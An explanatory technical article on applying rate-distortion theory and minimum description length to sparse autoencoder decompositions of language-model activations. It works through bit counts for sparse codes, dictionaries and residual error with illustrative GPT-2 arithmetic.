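# Rate-Distortion Accounting for Reconstruction Error in Interpretability Decompositions

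## Sparse dictionaries, their leftover error and the theory of lossy compression

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of learned features. The rewriting is almost never exact, so comparing two such decompositions requires weighing the length of the list against the size of the error. Since 2024, several papers have done this using rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, which means sending data in fewer bits and accepting an imperfect copy. These papers treat the list of features as a message. The rate is the number of bits needed to send it, and the distortion is the error in the copy. Most of the difficulty lies with the distortion, because there is no obvious way to express an error in bits.

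### Activations and shared directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for every token, called the activation, x. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, d is 768. A single number in this vector seldom has a meaning a person could name, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things in the input.

The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network can represent more features of its input as directions in activation space than the space has dimensions. A d-dimensional space holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap, and a readout of one picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this interference is rare and small when each feature is absent from most inputs,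 and that a nonlinear readout can suppress it, although doing so also shrinks the values of features that are present.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has a simple case of three colours in a two-dimensional space. The following arithmetic illustrates the trade-off but is not a published result. Suppose the directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart and each has length 1, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only red is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers red exactly. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads 1/2 and blue reads −1, so the same step recovers the right colours at half their strength.

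*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition in simple networks, with the caveat that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The accounting in bits does not depend on whether superposition occurs in real networks. A code for activations can be short even if its entries do not match the features the network uses, and Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, do not guarantee that they match.

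### Encoding, decoding and what remains

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, proposed SAEs as a way to disentangle features from superposition with nothing but unlabelled activations to train on. The standard design, which serves as the baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), has two steps:

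z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Wz + b

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation, multiplies by a matrix E, adds a second offset c, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. The result is z, a vector of D numbers, with D usually much larger than d and most of the entries zero. Each entry is the value for one learned direction, a column of W. A direction together with its value is a latent, and the full set of D directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its value, sums the results, and adds b back to get the reconstruction x̂. The sparse code for an activation is the list of latents with nonzero values, along with those values.

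Training adjusts E, W, b and c to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error. The other is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, weighted by λ. Counting the nonzero latents would express the aim more directly, but the count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty depends on the size of the latents as well as their number, so it shrinks latents that should be active. TopK SAEs avoid this penalty by keeping a fixed number of the most active latents for each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, fix that number only on average over a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

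The colour directions can again serve as an illustration, this time of a tiny dictionary with red at (1, 0) and green at (−1/2, √3/2). For the activation x = (0.9, 0.2), red alone with a coefficient of 0.9 gives the reconstruction (0.9, 0). This leaves an error of (0, 0.2), or a squared error of 0.04. Raising red's coefficient to about 1.02 and adding green at about 0.23 removes the error. The geometry does not determine whether one latent with a small error is better than two latents with none.

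Researchers usually report the outcome of training with two numbers, L0 and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The FVU is based on the residual, x − x̂, which is the activation minus its reconstruction. Some papers call this residual "dark matter". The FVU is the residual's mean squared length divided by the variance of the activations (their mean squared distance from their average). An SAE with perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that always returned the average activation would have an FVU of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that a public SAE on one layer of GPT-2 has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, and explains 93% of the variance. On average, about 0.26% of the dictionary is therefore active on each token, and the FVU is 0.07.

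### Two numbers and no exchange rate

Suppose another SAE trained on that layer has an L0 of 90 and an FVU of 0.05. It uses more latents and leaves less error, but we can't yet say whether it is better, because we haven't established how many latents a point of FVU is worth.

The λ in the training loss is a poor exchange rate between sparsity and accuracy because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If all the activations are multiplied by ten, the squared error grows a hundredfold but the L1 penalty only tenfold, so the same λ gives sparsity less weight relative to error. In practice, researchers tune λ, and the value they choose reflects a preference between sparsity and accuracy but doesn't justify it.

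One way to avoid the question is to hold one of the numbers fixed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compares designs at an L0 of 128, and elsewhere compares whole curves of error against sparsity for dictionaries of one size. If one curve lies below the other throughout, that design is better, however one weighs error against sparsity. But curves can cross, and often only two trained SAEs are available, with no curves. L0 is also hard to compare across dictionary sizes, since it takes more information to identify one latent among a million than one among a thousand. Comparison is harder still when the decompositions are of different kinds. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with codes whose units are small blocks of dimensions, using a criterion from outside both methods, the number of bits required to transmit an activation at a chosen distortion.

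### Shannon's rate-distortion function

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, posed the general form of the problem: given a tolerance for error, how few bits will do? Let X be the data and X̂ the copy, and choose a distortion function, typically the squared error between them. A compression scheme then amounts to a rule p(x̂|x) that fixes how likely each copy is for each original. The mutual information I(X; X̂) measures, in bits, how much a look at the copy reduces one's uncertainty about the original. Shannon's rate-distortion function is

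R(D) = the smallest I(X; X̂) over all rules p(x̂|x) whose average distortion is at most D

(The letter is an unlucky one. SAE papers use D for the size of the dictionary, but in R(D) it always means the distortion budget.)

*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) lists the main properties of the rate-distortion function, R(D). R(D) depends only on the distribution of the data and on the distortion function, so it bounds every possible compression algorithm. It never rises as the allowed distortion increases. It is also convex, so each successive equal cut in distortion requires at least as many additional bits as the one before, and generally more. R(D) has no known formula for most data.

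The Gaussian case is an exception. For a single Gaussian variable with variance σ² and squared error as the distortion, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, state the classical result:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ² / D) if D ≤ σ², and 0 otherwise

With a variance of 1 and an allowed squared error of 1/16, the rate is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. Lowering the allowed error to 1/64 raises the rate to 3 bits, because each additional bit divides the squared error by four. If the allowed error exceeds the variance, the sender can send nothing and the receiver can fill in the mean.

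The formula covers one Gaussian variable, and the coordinates of an activation are neither independent nor Gaussian. So although D/σ² is an FVU, and the 0.07 of the GPT-2 example is close to 1/16, we can't conclude that an activation at that quality needs about 2 bits for each of its 768 numbers. Tohfa and McQuinn (2026), in *Two bits about lossy compression*, show how much this can matter for maps of the sky. At an error of one percent, assigning the same number of bits to every component of a map took 6.6 bits per pixel, while a scheme that assigned few or no bits to the weak components took 4.1. A neural compressor that also exploited the non-Gaussian structure of the maps took 3.58, which is below the theoretical minimum for Gaussian data with the same power spectrum. Sparse features would be this kind of non-Gaussian structure, and an SAE relies on activations containing a good deal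 of it.

An SAE is also a very restricted compressor, because its copy has to be a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* distinguishes R(D) from the lowest rate that a limited family of schemes can reach at each distortion. This second curve, the family's rate-distortion frontier, never falls below R(D) and usually lies above it. The standard way to look for points on the frontier is to minimise rate + λ × distortion for various values of λ, although this can miss stretches where the frontier is not convex. The SAE loss has the same form, except that the L1 penalty stands in for the rate and λ multiplies that penalty instead of the error.

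### The sparse code as a message

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) makes the correspondence between SAEs and lossy compression explicit. A sender and a receiver agree on an SAE in advance, so both hold the dictionary. The sender encodes an activation and transmits only the sparse code, which the receiver decodes to obtain x̂. The residual is not transmitted. The paper takes L0 as the rate and the mean squared residual as the distortion, and defines the SAE frontier as the lowest L0 attainable at each level of error. L0 is a proxy for the rate, since the actual number of bits also depends on the size of the dictionary and the precision of the values. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a different proxy, the L1 total, which it interprets as a limited budget that the latents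 compete for. It also uses "compression" to describe the network's own packing of many features into few neurons, which happens before any SAE is applied and does not involve the residual.

If the two parties have not agreed on a dictionary, the sender has to send that too. The message is then a two-part code, with a description of the decoder followed by a description of the data given the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues, who treat their SAE this way, compare it to sending a program as source code along with the compiler. For large datasets they leave out the decoder's bits, because the sparse codes grow with the amount of data and the decoder does not. As a rough illustration, a decoder with 25,000 directions of 768 numbers, at 8 bits each, takes about 154 million bits. Over a billion tokens, that is 0.15 bits per token, which is small enough to ignore. Over a million tokens, it is 154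 bits per token, and the size of a wide dictionary would start to matter.

In a classical two-part code, the second part restores the data exactly, to whatever precision the data have. The message in *Interpretability as Compression* restores them only within a tolerance. The paper allows that tolerance to be either a reconstruction error or a change in the model's cross-entropy loss (the penalty for poor next-token predictions), which are quite different measures.

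Shannon's theory permits both. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) point out that a distortion can measure how much worse one predicts some quantity of interest from the compressed version, instead of comparing a copy with its original. Their example is a run of fair coin flips. Recording 1,000 flips exactly takes 1,000 bits. If no one will ask about anything that depends on their order, the number of heads is enough to answer every question without loss, and it fits in 10 bits, even though the sequence can't be recovered from it.

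There are three ways to account for the residual of an SAE. Lossless accounting adds to the rate the bits needed to send the residual at a fixed precision. A lossy criterion sets an error tolerance and compares the rates of the decompositions that meet it, adding no bits for the remaining error. Task-loss distortion measures how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation, regardless of the residual's size.

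## Counting the bits in a sparse code

For each token, the sender has to tell the receiver which latents are active and how strongly. Researchers measure the size of that message in several ways, not all of them in bits. The simplest measures leave out most of what determines the length of a real message. Calculations marked as illustrations below are not published results.

### Counting latents and adding up their values

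*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, quantifies sparsity with L0, the usual measure. L0 doesn't account for the size of the dictionary, the precision of the values, or how easily the receiver could guess which latents are active.

*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) studies codes in which exactly k out of m units switch on for each input. Classical sparsity measures give two such codes the same score even if one uses a random set of units for each input and the other always uses the same set. One of the paper's examples has 16 active units out of 1,024. As an illustration, both codes would have an L0 of 16 at that size, but a random choice of units takes about 116 bits to send, while a fixed choice takes none because the receiver already knows it.

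L1, the sum of the latents' values, corresponds to a code length if the nonzero values follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability falls by a constant factor for each unit of size. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P, so the bits for each value grow linearly with the value, and the total is L1 times a constant, plus a fixed number of bits per latent. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, start from this model for image patches. They encode the positions of the nonzero values separately, since L1 does not record which latents are active. They also treat the scale of the exponential as unknown, which makes the bits for a value grow with its logarithm instead.

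Another problem is that L1 depends on the units. Doubling the length of every dictionary direction and halving every latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves L1. Dictionary learning normally limits each direction to length 1 for this reason. The number of bits need not change, because the sender can also halve the rounding step.

### Naming the active latents

Ayonrinde and colleagues give a simple upper bound in bits:

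bits per token ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Each active latent takes B bits for its value and log₂ D bits to identify it among the D in the dictionary. For the public GPT-2 SAE, L0 is 65 and D is 25,000, so identifying one latent takes about 14.6 bits. The paper sets B at 7, enough for an 8-bit number without its sign bit, because the latents are never negative. The total is 65 × 21.6, or 1,405 bits per token, and about two thirds of those bits identify latents. The raw activation has 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at 7 bits each.

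The paper calls this comparison "slightly unfair" because the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the raw code loses nothing. "Slightly" seems to understate the difference. Suppose the raw code may also leave an error of 7% of the variance in each of its 768 numbers. No distribution with a given variance needs more bits than a Gaussian, so the Gaussian formula, ½ log₂(1/0.07), gives an upper bound of 1.92 bits per number on the theoretical minimum. That makes 1,473 bits per token without a dictionary. Practical schemes need somewhat more than this bound, and schemes that exploit correlations between the numbers need less. Either way, most of the apparent fourfold reduction in bits comes from the difference in error.

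The SAE's figure is also too high. Listing 65 latents one by one transmits their order, which the receiver doesn't need. Sending only the set takes log₂ (D choose L0) bits, where D is the number of latents and L0 is the number active. For D = 25,000 and L0 = 65, this is about 647.5 bits instead of 950. Adding 455 bits for the values gives a total of about 1,103 bits, down from 1,405. Like the figures in the next paragraph, this total is illustrative.

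Ramírez and Sapiro use this set-coding cost, plus log₂ D bits to say how many latents are active, which would add about 15 bits here. A TopK SAE would not need them, since it always has the same number. *BitSparse* (2026), which is about storing the activations of ReLU layers in less memory, arrives at nearly the same total by treating each entry as zero or nonzero independently of the others. Its formula for the bits per entry is

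h₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ)(d − 1)

where ρ is the fraction of zeros, h₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability, and d is the width of the number format. With 25,000 entries, 0.26% of them nonzero, and 8-bit numbers, it gives 1,107 bits. The paper proves that this is an upper bound for real activations, because uneven values and correlations between entries can only lower the entropy.

Set coding also lets us compare SAEs with decompositions built differently. The block code in *Structuring Sparsity* specifies only which blocks are active, and each block covers several directions. For example, specifying 64 directions out of 25,000 takes about 639 bits, but specifying 16 blocks of four out of 6,250 takes about 157. Both codes then send 64 values. The block code keeps this advantage only if the directions in a block tend to be useful together. Otherwise, it needs more blocks to reach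 the same error. *Structuring Sparsity* reports the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best size decreased within that range as the dictionary widened.

### The entropy of each latent

Set coding treats every set of 65 latents as equally likely, although some latents are active far more often than others. For a more exact measure, Ayonrinde and colleagues round each latent's values into bins, count how often each bin occurs (including zero), and compute the latent's entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the frequency of a bin. The rate is the sum of these entropies over the dictionary.

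Suppose that 40 of the 65 active latents come from a group of 400, each active on 10% of tokens, and the other 25 come from the remaining 24,600. Identifying the active latents then takes about 472 bits per token, compared with 652 if all 25,000 were equally common, even though L0 is the same in both cases. The values can also take fewer than 7 bits each if they cluster.

The bit count depends on the bin width. Halving the width adds roughly one bit per active value, or 65 bits per token in the GPT-2 example. Wider bins save bits but add rounding error, so the rate and the distortion have to be measured with the same bins. Ayonrinde and colleagues reduce the precision until the loss moves outside a set tolerance. For 8 × 8 patches of natural images, Ramírez and Sapiro found no practical benefit in bins narrower than 16, and the rounding error was negligible next to the error already left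 by the sparse code.

Summing the entropies ignores correlations between latents. If two latents usually fire together, encoding them jointly would take fewer bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues deliberately accept the longer code because they want explanations with "independent additivity", meaning that one can understand each latent without knowing the values of the others. A code length that is a sum over individual latents matches that requirement.

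### Splitting a feature

Larger SAEs often replace a broad latent with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a dictionary with dozens of latents for the letter "P" in different contexts. Their toy model has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has one latent for each feature and uses both latents when both features are present. A split dictionary has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and A and B together, and never uses more than one at a time. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activation equally well.

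If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the features and p_AB is the probability that both occur, L0 is p_A + p_B without splitting and p_A + p_B − p_AB with splitting. The split dictionary therefore has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. L1 is also lower with splitting. If A and B are perpendicular directions of length 1, the combined latent needs a value of √2 to reproduce their sum, while two separate latents need values totalling 2.

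In bits, writing H(p) for the entropy of an event with probability p, the costs are

without splitting: H(p_A) + H(p_B)

with splitting: H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

The table gives an illustration in which A and B each occur on 10% of tokens.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
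| 5% of tokens (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

When the features are independent, the split dictionary needs more bits despite its lower L0. It needs fewer once the two features occur together on about 2.5% of tokens. A designer minimising bits would split A and B only if they occurred together often enough to justify a separate latent for the combination, which seems sensible.

However, the rule depends on coding the latents separately. Both dictionaries convey the same information, namely which of A and B are present, so an ideal joint code would have the same length for either, about 0.848 bits in the correlated case. The two-latent dictionary needs 0.938 bits because separate coding doesn't use the correlation between A and B. Separate coding adds fewer bits to the split dictionary. The comparison in bits therefore favours latents that are close to statistically independent.

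A and B can also be a category and a subcategory, such as "animal" and "bird", the example Ayonrinde and colleagues use. A conventional SAE can have one latent for birds and another for all other animals, so that at most one is active. Alternatively, the sender can first say whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird. As another illustration, suppose half the inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds. The conventional code then has an L0 of 0.5 and takes 1.62 bits, while the hierarchical code has an L0 of 0.75 and takes 1.5 bits. The hierarchical code is never longer, but choosing the code with the lower L0 would always rule it out.

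### Paying for the dictionary

These figures leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which Ramírez and Sapiro include. With n data samples, they round the dictionary's entries to steps of 1/√n, because more data justify a more precise dictionary. For p directions of m numbers each, the description length then includes the term (mp/2) log₂ n, which grows only logarithmically with n.

For the GPT-2 dictionary, this term falls below 1% of the sparse code's 1,103 bits when divided over around 21 million tokens. Comparing two dictionaries can require more data, since their sparse codes may differ by only a few bits.

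This averaging works only if the dictionary does not grow with the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an extreme SAE with a separate latent for every possible 128-token sequence, so that L0 is 1 and D is 50,257¹²⁸. Naming one latent takes 1,999 bits. The paper multiplies this by the 7 bits for the value to get 13,993 bits per token, but its own bound adds them, which gives 2,006. The corrected total is more than the ordinary SAE's 1,405 bits but well below the raw activation's 5,376, which is suspicious for a code with no reconstruction error.

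The saving exists only because the bit count leaves out the dictionary. If a dictionary listed every activation in a billion-token dataset, pointing to the right entry would take only 30 bits per token, but each entry would take thousands of bits to send and might be used once. Leaving out the dictionary is reasonable for a fixed SAE tested on plenty of new data, but not for a dictionary that can grow until it memorises the data.

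Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* proposed finding the right number of features by counting the information in both the code and the dictionary. The researchers generated sparse vectors, projected them randomly into 32 dimensions, and fitted dictionaries of various sizes. They estimated the information in each matrix from a 100-bin histogram of its entries. When they plotted squared error against total information, the curve turned back on itself, or "bounced", where the dictionary had the true number of features. The experiment used synthetic data, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results at a lab meeting. A single histogram for the whole code also misses the differences between common and rare latents that Ayonrinde and colleagues' measure captures.

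### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues apply rate-distortion theory twice, to the network itself and then to the SAE. Write X for the network's input, H for the activation at one layer (h for a single token), and ĥ for its reconstruction. The two problems are

network: the smallest I(X; H) for which the average task error is within a tolerance

SAE: the smallest average ‖z‖₁ for which the average ‖h − ĥ‖² is within a tolerance

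In the network's problem, the rate is the information that the layer keeps about the input. The number of neurons, N, limits this rate only if each neuron has limited precision, since a single exact real number could carry any amount of information. When the layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features are in superposition. The SAE then codes the layer's activation a second time.

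The network's rate-distortion problem is only loosely related to the SAE's. The network's rate is measured in bits and its distortion is poor task performance, while the SAE's rate is a sum of activation values and its distortion is squared error. Some of an SAE's L1 norm can therefore come from encoding parts of the activation that the network never uses. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that a reconstruction may preserve irrelevant details and miss what the computation needs.

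From the SAE, they compute a number of "effective features", F. Let p_i be latent i's share of the total activation, added up over all latents and all samples. Then

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give an F of 4. If one latent has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.18. *Binary Sparse Codes* bases its measure of how evenly a code uses its units on the same entropy, but uses each unit's share of the firing instead of its share of the activation.

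Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons that the layer would need to hold its features without interference, and F/N as the degree of superposition. In toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, F computed from an SAE correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken from the network's weights. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active at some point. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but the caption to its plot gives 10,000. They advise comparing F only between networks measured in the same way, because F depends on the SAE's settings. With a weak L1 penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew.

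F is a count of channels and can't serve as a code length. The paper appeals to Shannon's source coding theorem, but here that theorem gives log₂ F, the average number of bits needed to name one latent drawn at random in proportion to its share of the activation. A token's message must identify all of its active latents and give their values, and F includes neither the number of active latents nor the precision of their values. Suppose 1,000 latents have equal shares. F is 1,000 whether each token uses one latent or a hundred, but naming the active latents takes about 10 bits in the first case and 464 in the second.

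F and the bit count can move in opposite directions. In the correlated version of the A and B example, splitting reduces the message from 0.938 to 0.859 bits but raises F from 2 to almost 3.

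## Charging the leftover error in full, as a lossless code does

With a lossless code, the receiver must recover the activation itself, rounded to an agreed precision. The sender transmits the sparse code and then the residual, which the receiver adds to the reconstruction. An inaccurate decomposition leaves a large residual, which takes many bits to send. Sparsity and accuracy are therefore both measured in bits, so no one has to choose how to weight one against the other. Calculations below without a named source are illustrations, not published results.

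### The cost of a Gaussian residual

The sender first rounds each of the residual's d numbers to a multiple of some step δ. If the step is small compared with the residual, a rounded residual r has a probability of about p(r) × δᵈ, where p is the probability density. An ideal code therefore uses −log₂ p(r) − d log₂ δ bits.

Now suppose that the sender uses a code designed for Gaussian residuals with mean 0 and covariance Σ, the matrix that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The average cost is

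bits for the residual = ½ log₂ det(2πeΣ) − d log₂ δ

Here e is the constant 2.718, and the determinant of Σ is the product of the residual's variances along d perpendicular directions in which its components are uncorrelated. For a single coordinate with variance v, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(2πe v) − log₂ δ. With a step of 0.01, a coordinate of variance 1 takes 8.69 bits and one of variance 0.07 takes 6.77.

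This formula holds even if the residuals aren't Gaussian, because a Gaussian code has the same average length for any residuals with covariance Σ. For non-Gaussian residuals, a code fitted to their actual distribution would be shorter. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which the sender covers the data with balls and transmits the number of the ball that contains each vector. When the balls are small, the length of this code is close to the Gaussian rate-distortion function.

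The step δ drops out when we compare two decompositions, A and B, of the same activations. Both totals contain −d log₂ δ, so the difference between them is

rate of A − rate of B + ½ log₂(det Σ_A / det Σ_B)

Ramírez and Sapiro call the precision term "inconsequential for model selection", but add that the approximation behind it often fails in their own work, where the steps are large. Suppose the step is 0.5 and a better decomposition halves the residual's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.05. The formula gives a saving of 1 bit per coordinate, but the true saving is about 0.11 bits because almost all the residuals already rounded to zero, and further reductions would save almost nothing.

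### When a latent pays for itself

For the public GPT-2 SAE, the activation has 768 coordinates and the FVU is 0.07. If we assume that the activation varies equally in all directions, and the residual does too, the SAE reduces the cost of each coordinate by ½ log₂(1/0.07) bits. Over 768 coordinates the saving is

384 × log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits per token

The sparse code takes 1,405 bits per token by the loose bound, which leaves a net saving of 68 bits. If the SAE explained 92% of the variance instead of 93%, the code would use 6 bits more per token than it saved. The shorter count of 1,103 bits, which excludes the bits for the order of the latents, raises the net saving at 93% to 370 bits.

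The saving equals the length of the dictionary-free Gaussian code with a 7% error. With equal variances, the SAE therefore shortens the full message only if its sparse code is shorter than that Gaussian code. This baseline matters when deciding whether an SAE is worth having, but not when comparing SAEs, because it is the same for all of them.

We can also ask when one more latent is worthwhile. By the loose bound, it costs 21.6 bits. To recover them, it must cut the residual variance by a fraction f that satisfies

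384 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) = 21.6

which gives f ≈ 3.8%. If the sender transmits the active latents as a set, the 66th latent costs about 15.6 bits and has to cut the variance by only 2.8%. The threshold also falls with the width of the model, because a proportional cut saves bits on every coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates and a cost of 21.6 bits, it is about 0.7%.

This gives the conversion from error to bits that was missing from the comparison between an SAE with an L0 of 65 and an FVU of 0.07 and another with an L0 of 90 and an FVU of 0.05. The second needs 384 × log₂(0.07/0.05), or 186, fewer bits for the residual. Its 25 additional latents add 540 bits by the loose bound and about 383 with set coding, so the first SAE is better. Even with set coding, the second would need an FVU below about 0.035 to be better.

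Measured residuals support the same conclusion. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists them for SAEs with 8,192 latents, trained on embeddings of the COCO collection of captioned photographs. For BGE-base, a text-embedding model with 768-dimensional vectors, the residual falls from 0.1875 with 32 active latents to 0.1619 with 64. The additional latents save about 81 bits on the residual if these figures are squared lengths, or about 163 if they are lengths. Identifying the 32 additional latents takes about 237 bits, before the sender transmits any of their values. In either case they add more bits than they save, at least if the residual shrinks in the same proportion in every direction.

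### Directions with unequal variance

That last condition is a strong one. In general, the saving from an SAE is

½ log₂(det Σ_x / det Σ_r)

where Σ_x is the covariance of the activations and Σ_r that of the residuals. The determinant multiplies variances together, so halving the variance along any one direction saves half a bit, however large or small that variance was. The FVU adds the variances instead, so the largest ones dominate it.

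Suppose that ten of the 768 directions hold 95% of the activation's variance in equal shares, and the other 758 share the remaining 5% equally. Starting from the raw activation, halving the residual variance in one large direction saves half a bit and lowers the FVU by 0.0475. Doing the same in one small direction also saves half a bit, but lowers the FVU by only about 0.00003.

An SAE could reach an FVU of 0.07 on these activations by reconstructing only the ten large directions and none of the other 758, which would save about 28 bits per token. Another SAE with the same FVU could reduce every direction to 7% of its original variance and save the full 1,473 bits. Under the lossless charge, these two SAEs differ by more bits than the whole sparse code takes, so the FVU alone doesn't determine how many bits a residual takes to encode. A break-even calculation for a real SAE requires the full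 covariance of its residuals.

The log-determinant has an awkward property at the other extreme. If an SAE reconstructs one direction perfectly, the determinant of the residual covariance is zero and the formula gives an infinite saving. The rounding step prevents this in a real code, and *Structuring Sparsity* deals with it by setting a floor. Its residual term is

the sum of ½ log₂(v/τ) over all directions whose residual variance v exceeds τ

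where τ is the tolerated variance. (The paper writes δ for this floor, which is a variance rather than a rounding step.) It charges for the values of the latents down to the same floor. Larger blocks reduce the residual term but add to the cost of the values, and the shortest description has to balance the two.

With a hard floor, the charge is lossless above τ and lossy below it. In its calculations, however, *Structuring Sparsity* replaces each term with the smooth version ½ log₂(1 + v/τ), to avoid an abrupt change as a variance crosses the floor. The smooth version still charges for error within the tolerance. For example, a residual with 7% of the variance in each of 768 directions is charged 0 bits under a hard floor of 10%, but about 294 bits under the smooth version.

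### The SAE loss as a lossless code

The usual way to train an SAE, by minimising squared error plus a sparsity penalty, already amounts to a lossless charge of a particular kind. Suppose that the sender codes the residual as Gaussian noise with a fixed variance s in every direction. The cost of a residual r is then

‖r‖² / (2s ln 2) + (d/2) log₂(2πs) − d log₂ δ

Only the first term depends on the residual. If each active latent costs b bits, the part of the message that can change is ‖r‖² / (2s ln 2) + b × L0. Multiplying by 2s ln 2 doesn't affect which decomposition has the lowest total, and gives

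‖r‖² + λ × L0, with λ = 2 ln 2 × s × b

A penalty per active latent therefore implies a noise variance. For the GPT-2 illustration, with s = 0.07 and b = 21.6, λ is about 2.10. Someone who trains with a smaller λ and the same bits per latent treats smaller errors as worth removing. If all the activations grow tenfold, the noise variance grows a hundredfold, and λ must grow by the same factor.

*Structuring Sparsity* derives the same relation for blocks. Its penalty is the noise variance multiplied by a logarithmic term for switching on a block, which depends on how rarely the block is active and how large a region its values can occupy. The paper's formula lacks the factor of 2 because it uses half the squared error. For an L1 penalty, which corresponds to an exponential distribution of values, the weight is 2s/m, where m is the distribution's mean.

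*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets its training objective as a total code length. It treats the squared error as the code length of the residual, an L1 penalty as that of the coefficients, and a penalty on the largest coefficient of each dictionary direction as the code length added by including that direction at all. The squared error has a weight of 1, which for a Gaussian code length in nats corresponds to a noise variance of exactly ½, whatever the scale of the data.

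The alternative is to fit s to the residuals. The best value is their average squared length divided by d. The first term of the residuals' code length then averages to a constant, leaving (d/2) log₂ s plus terms that are the same for every decomposition. This makes the code length logarithmic in the error, whereas with a fixed s it is linear. Rescaling the activations now adds the same number of bits to every decomposition's total, so it can't change the ranking.

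Each new latent must remove a fixed amount of squared error under a linear charge, but a fixed fraction of the remaining error under a logarithmic one. The table shows the difference for 768 coordinates of variance 1, with 21.6 bits per latent and the fixed variance set at 0.07.

| FVU before adding a latent | Squared error left | Cut needed, linear charge | Cut needed, logarithmic charge |
|---|---|---|---|
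| 0.30 | 230 | 2.10 (0.9%) | 8.81 (3.8%) |
| 0.07 | 53.8 | 2.10 (3.9%) | 2.06 (3.8%) |
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 2.10 (27%) | 0.29 (3.8%) |

The two charges nearly agree when the assumed variance matches the actual one. When an SAE's errors are large, the linear charge justifies adding latents that the logarithmic charge would not. Once the errors are small, it justifies almost none, because under this charge error well below the assumed noise level is not worth removing. The logarithmic charge has no such level, so proportional reductions in error remain worthwhile until the residual approaches the rounding step. Training an SAE with a fixed λ therefore implicitly sets a rough error tolerance.

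### A complete description length for dictionary learning

Earlier work on image denoising used the linear charge with good reason, because the noise in the images had a known variance. Ramírez and Sapiro object that the error of a sparse model is not only noise. It also contains systematic misfit, the parts of the clean signal that the dictionary can't express in a few directions. Their total description length is

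L(error) + L(coefficients) + L(dictionary)

and they model each number in the error as the sum of Gaussian noise with a known variance and a misfit with a Laplacian distribution, which has heavier tails. For large errors, the cost then grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, so a few badly reconstructed pixels have less influence on the result. The scale of the misfit is unknown, and they average over possible scales, which makes the charge for large errors flatter still. They round the error to the same steps as the data. For 8-bit images, with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the step is 1.

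This choice of step avoids a problem with activations: their precision depends on the number format the model runs in, and reducing it may not affect the model's behaviour. A digital image doesn't have this problem because it has a fixed precision, beyond which there is nothing to send.

To find the sparse code for an image patch, Ramírez and Sapiro's algorithm starts with no active directions. At each step it tries changing each coefficient in turn, computes the resulting total description length, and keeps the change that shortens the total most. It stops when no change helps, so no one has to set the sparsity or a penalty weight. Ramírez and Sapiro choose the dictionary size in the same way, either by adding directions while the total falls or by starting with a large dictionary and removing directions that add more to the total than they save.

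With a dictionary of 250 directions, the method in *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010) compressed test images from 8 bits per pixel to 4.1. The more elaborate error model contributed little to this, since learning the dictionary with ordinary squared error gave 4.12 bits per pixel instead of 4.08.

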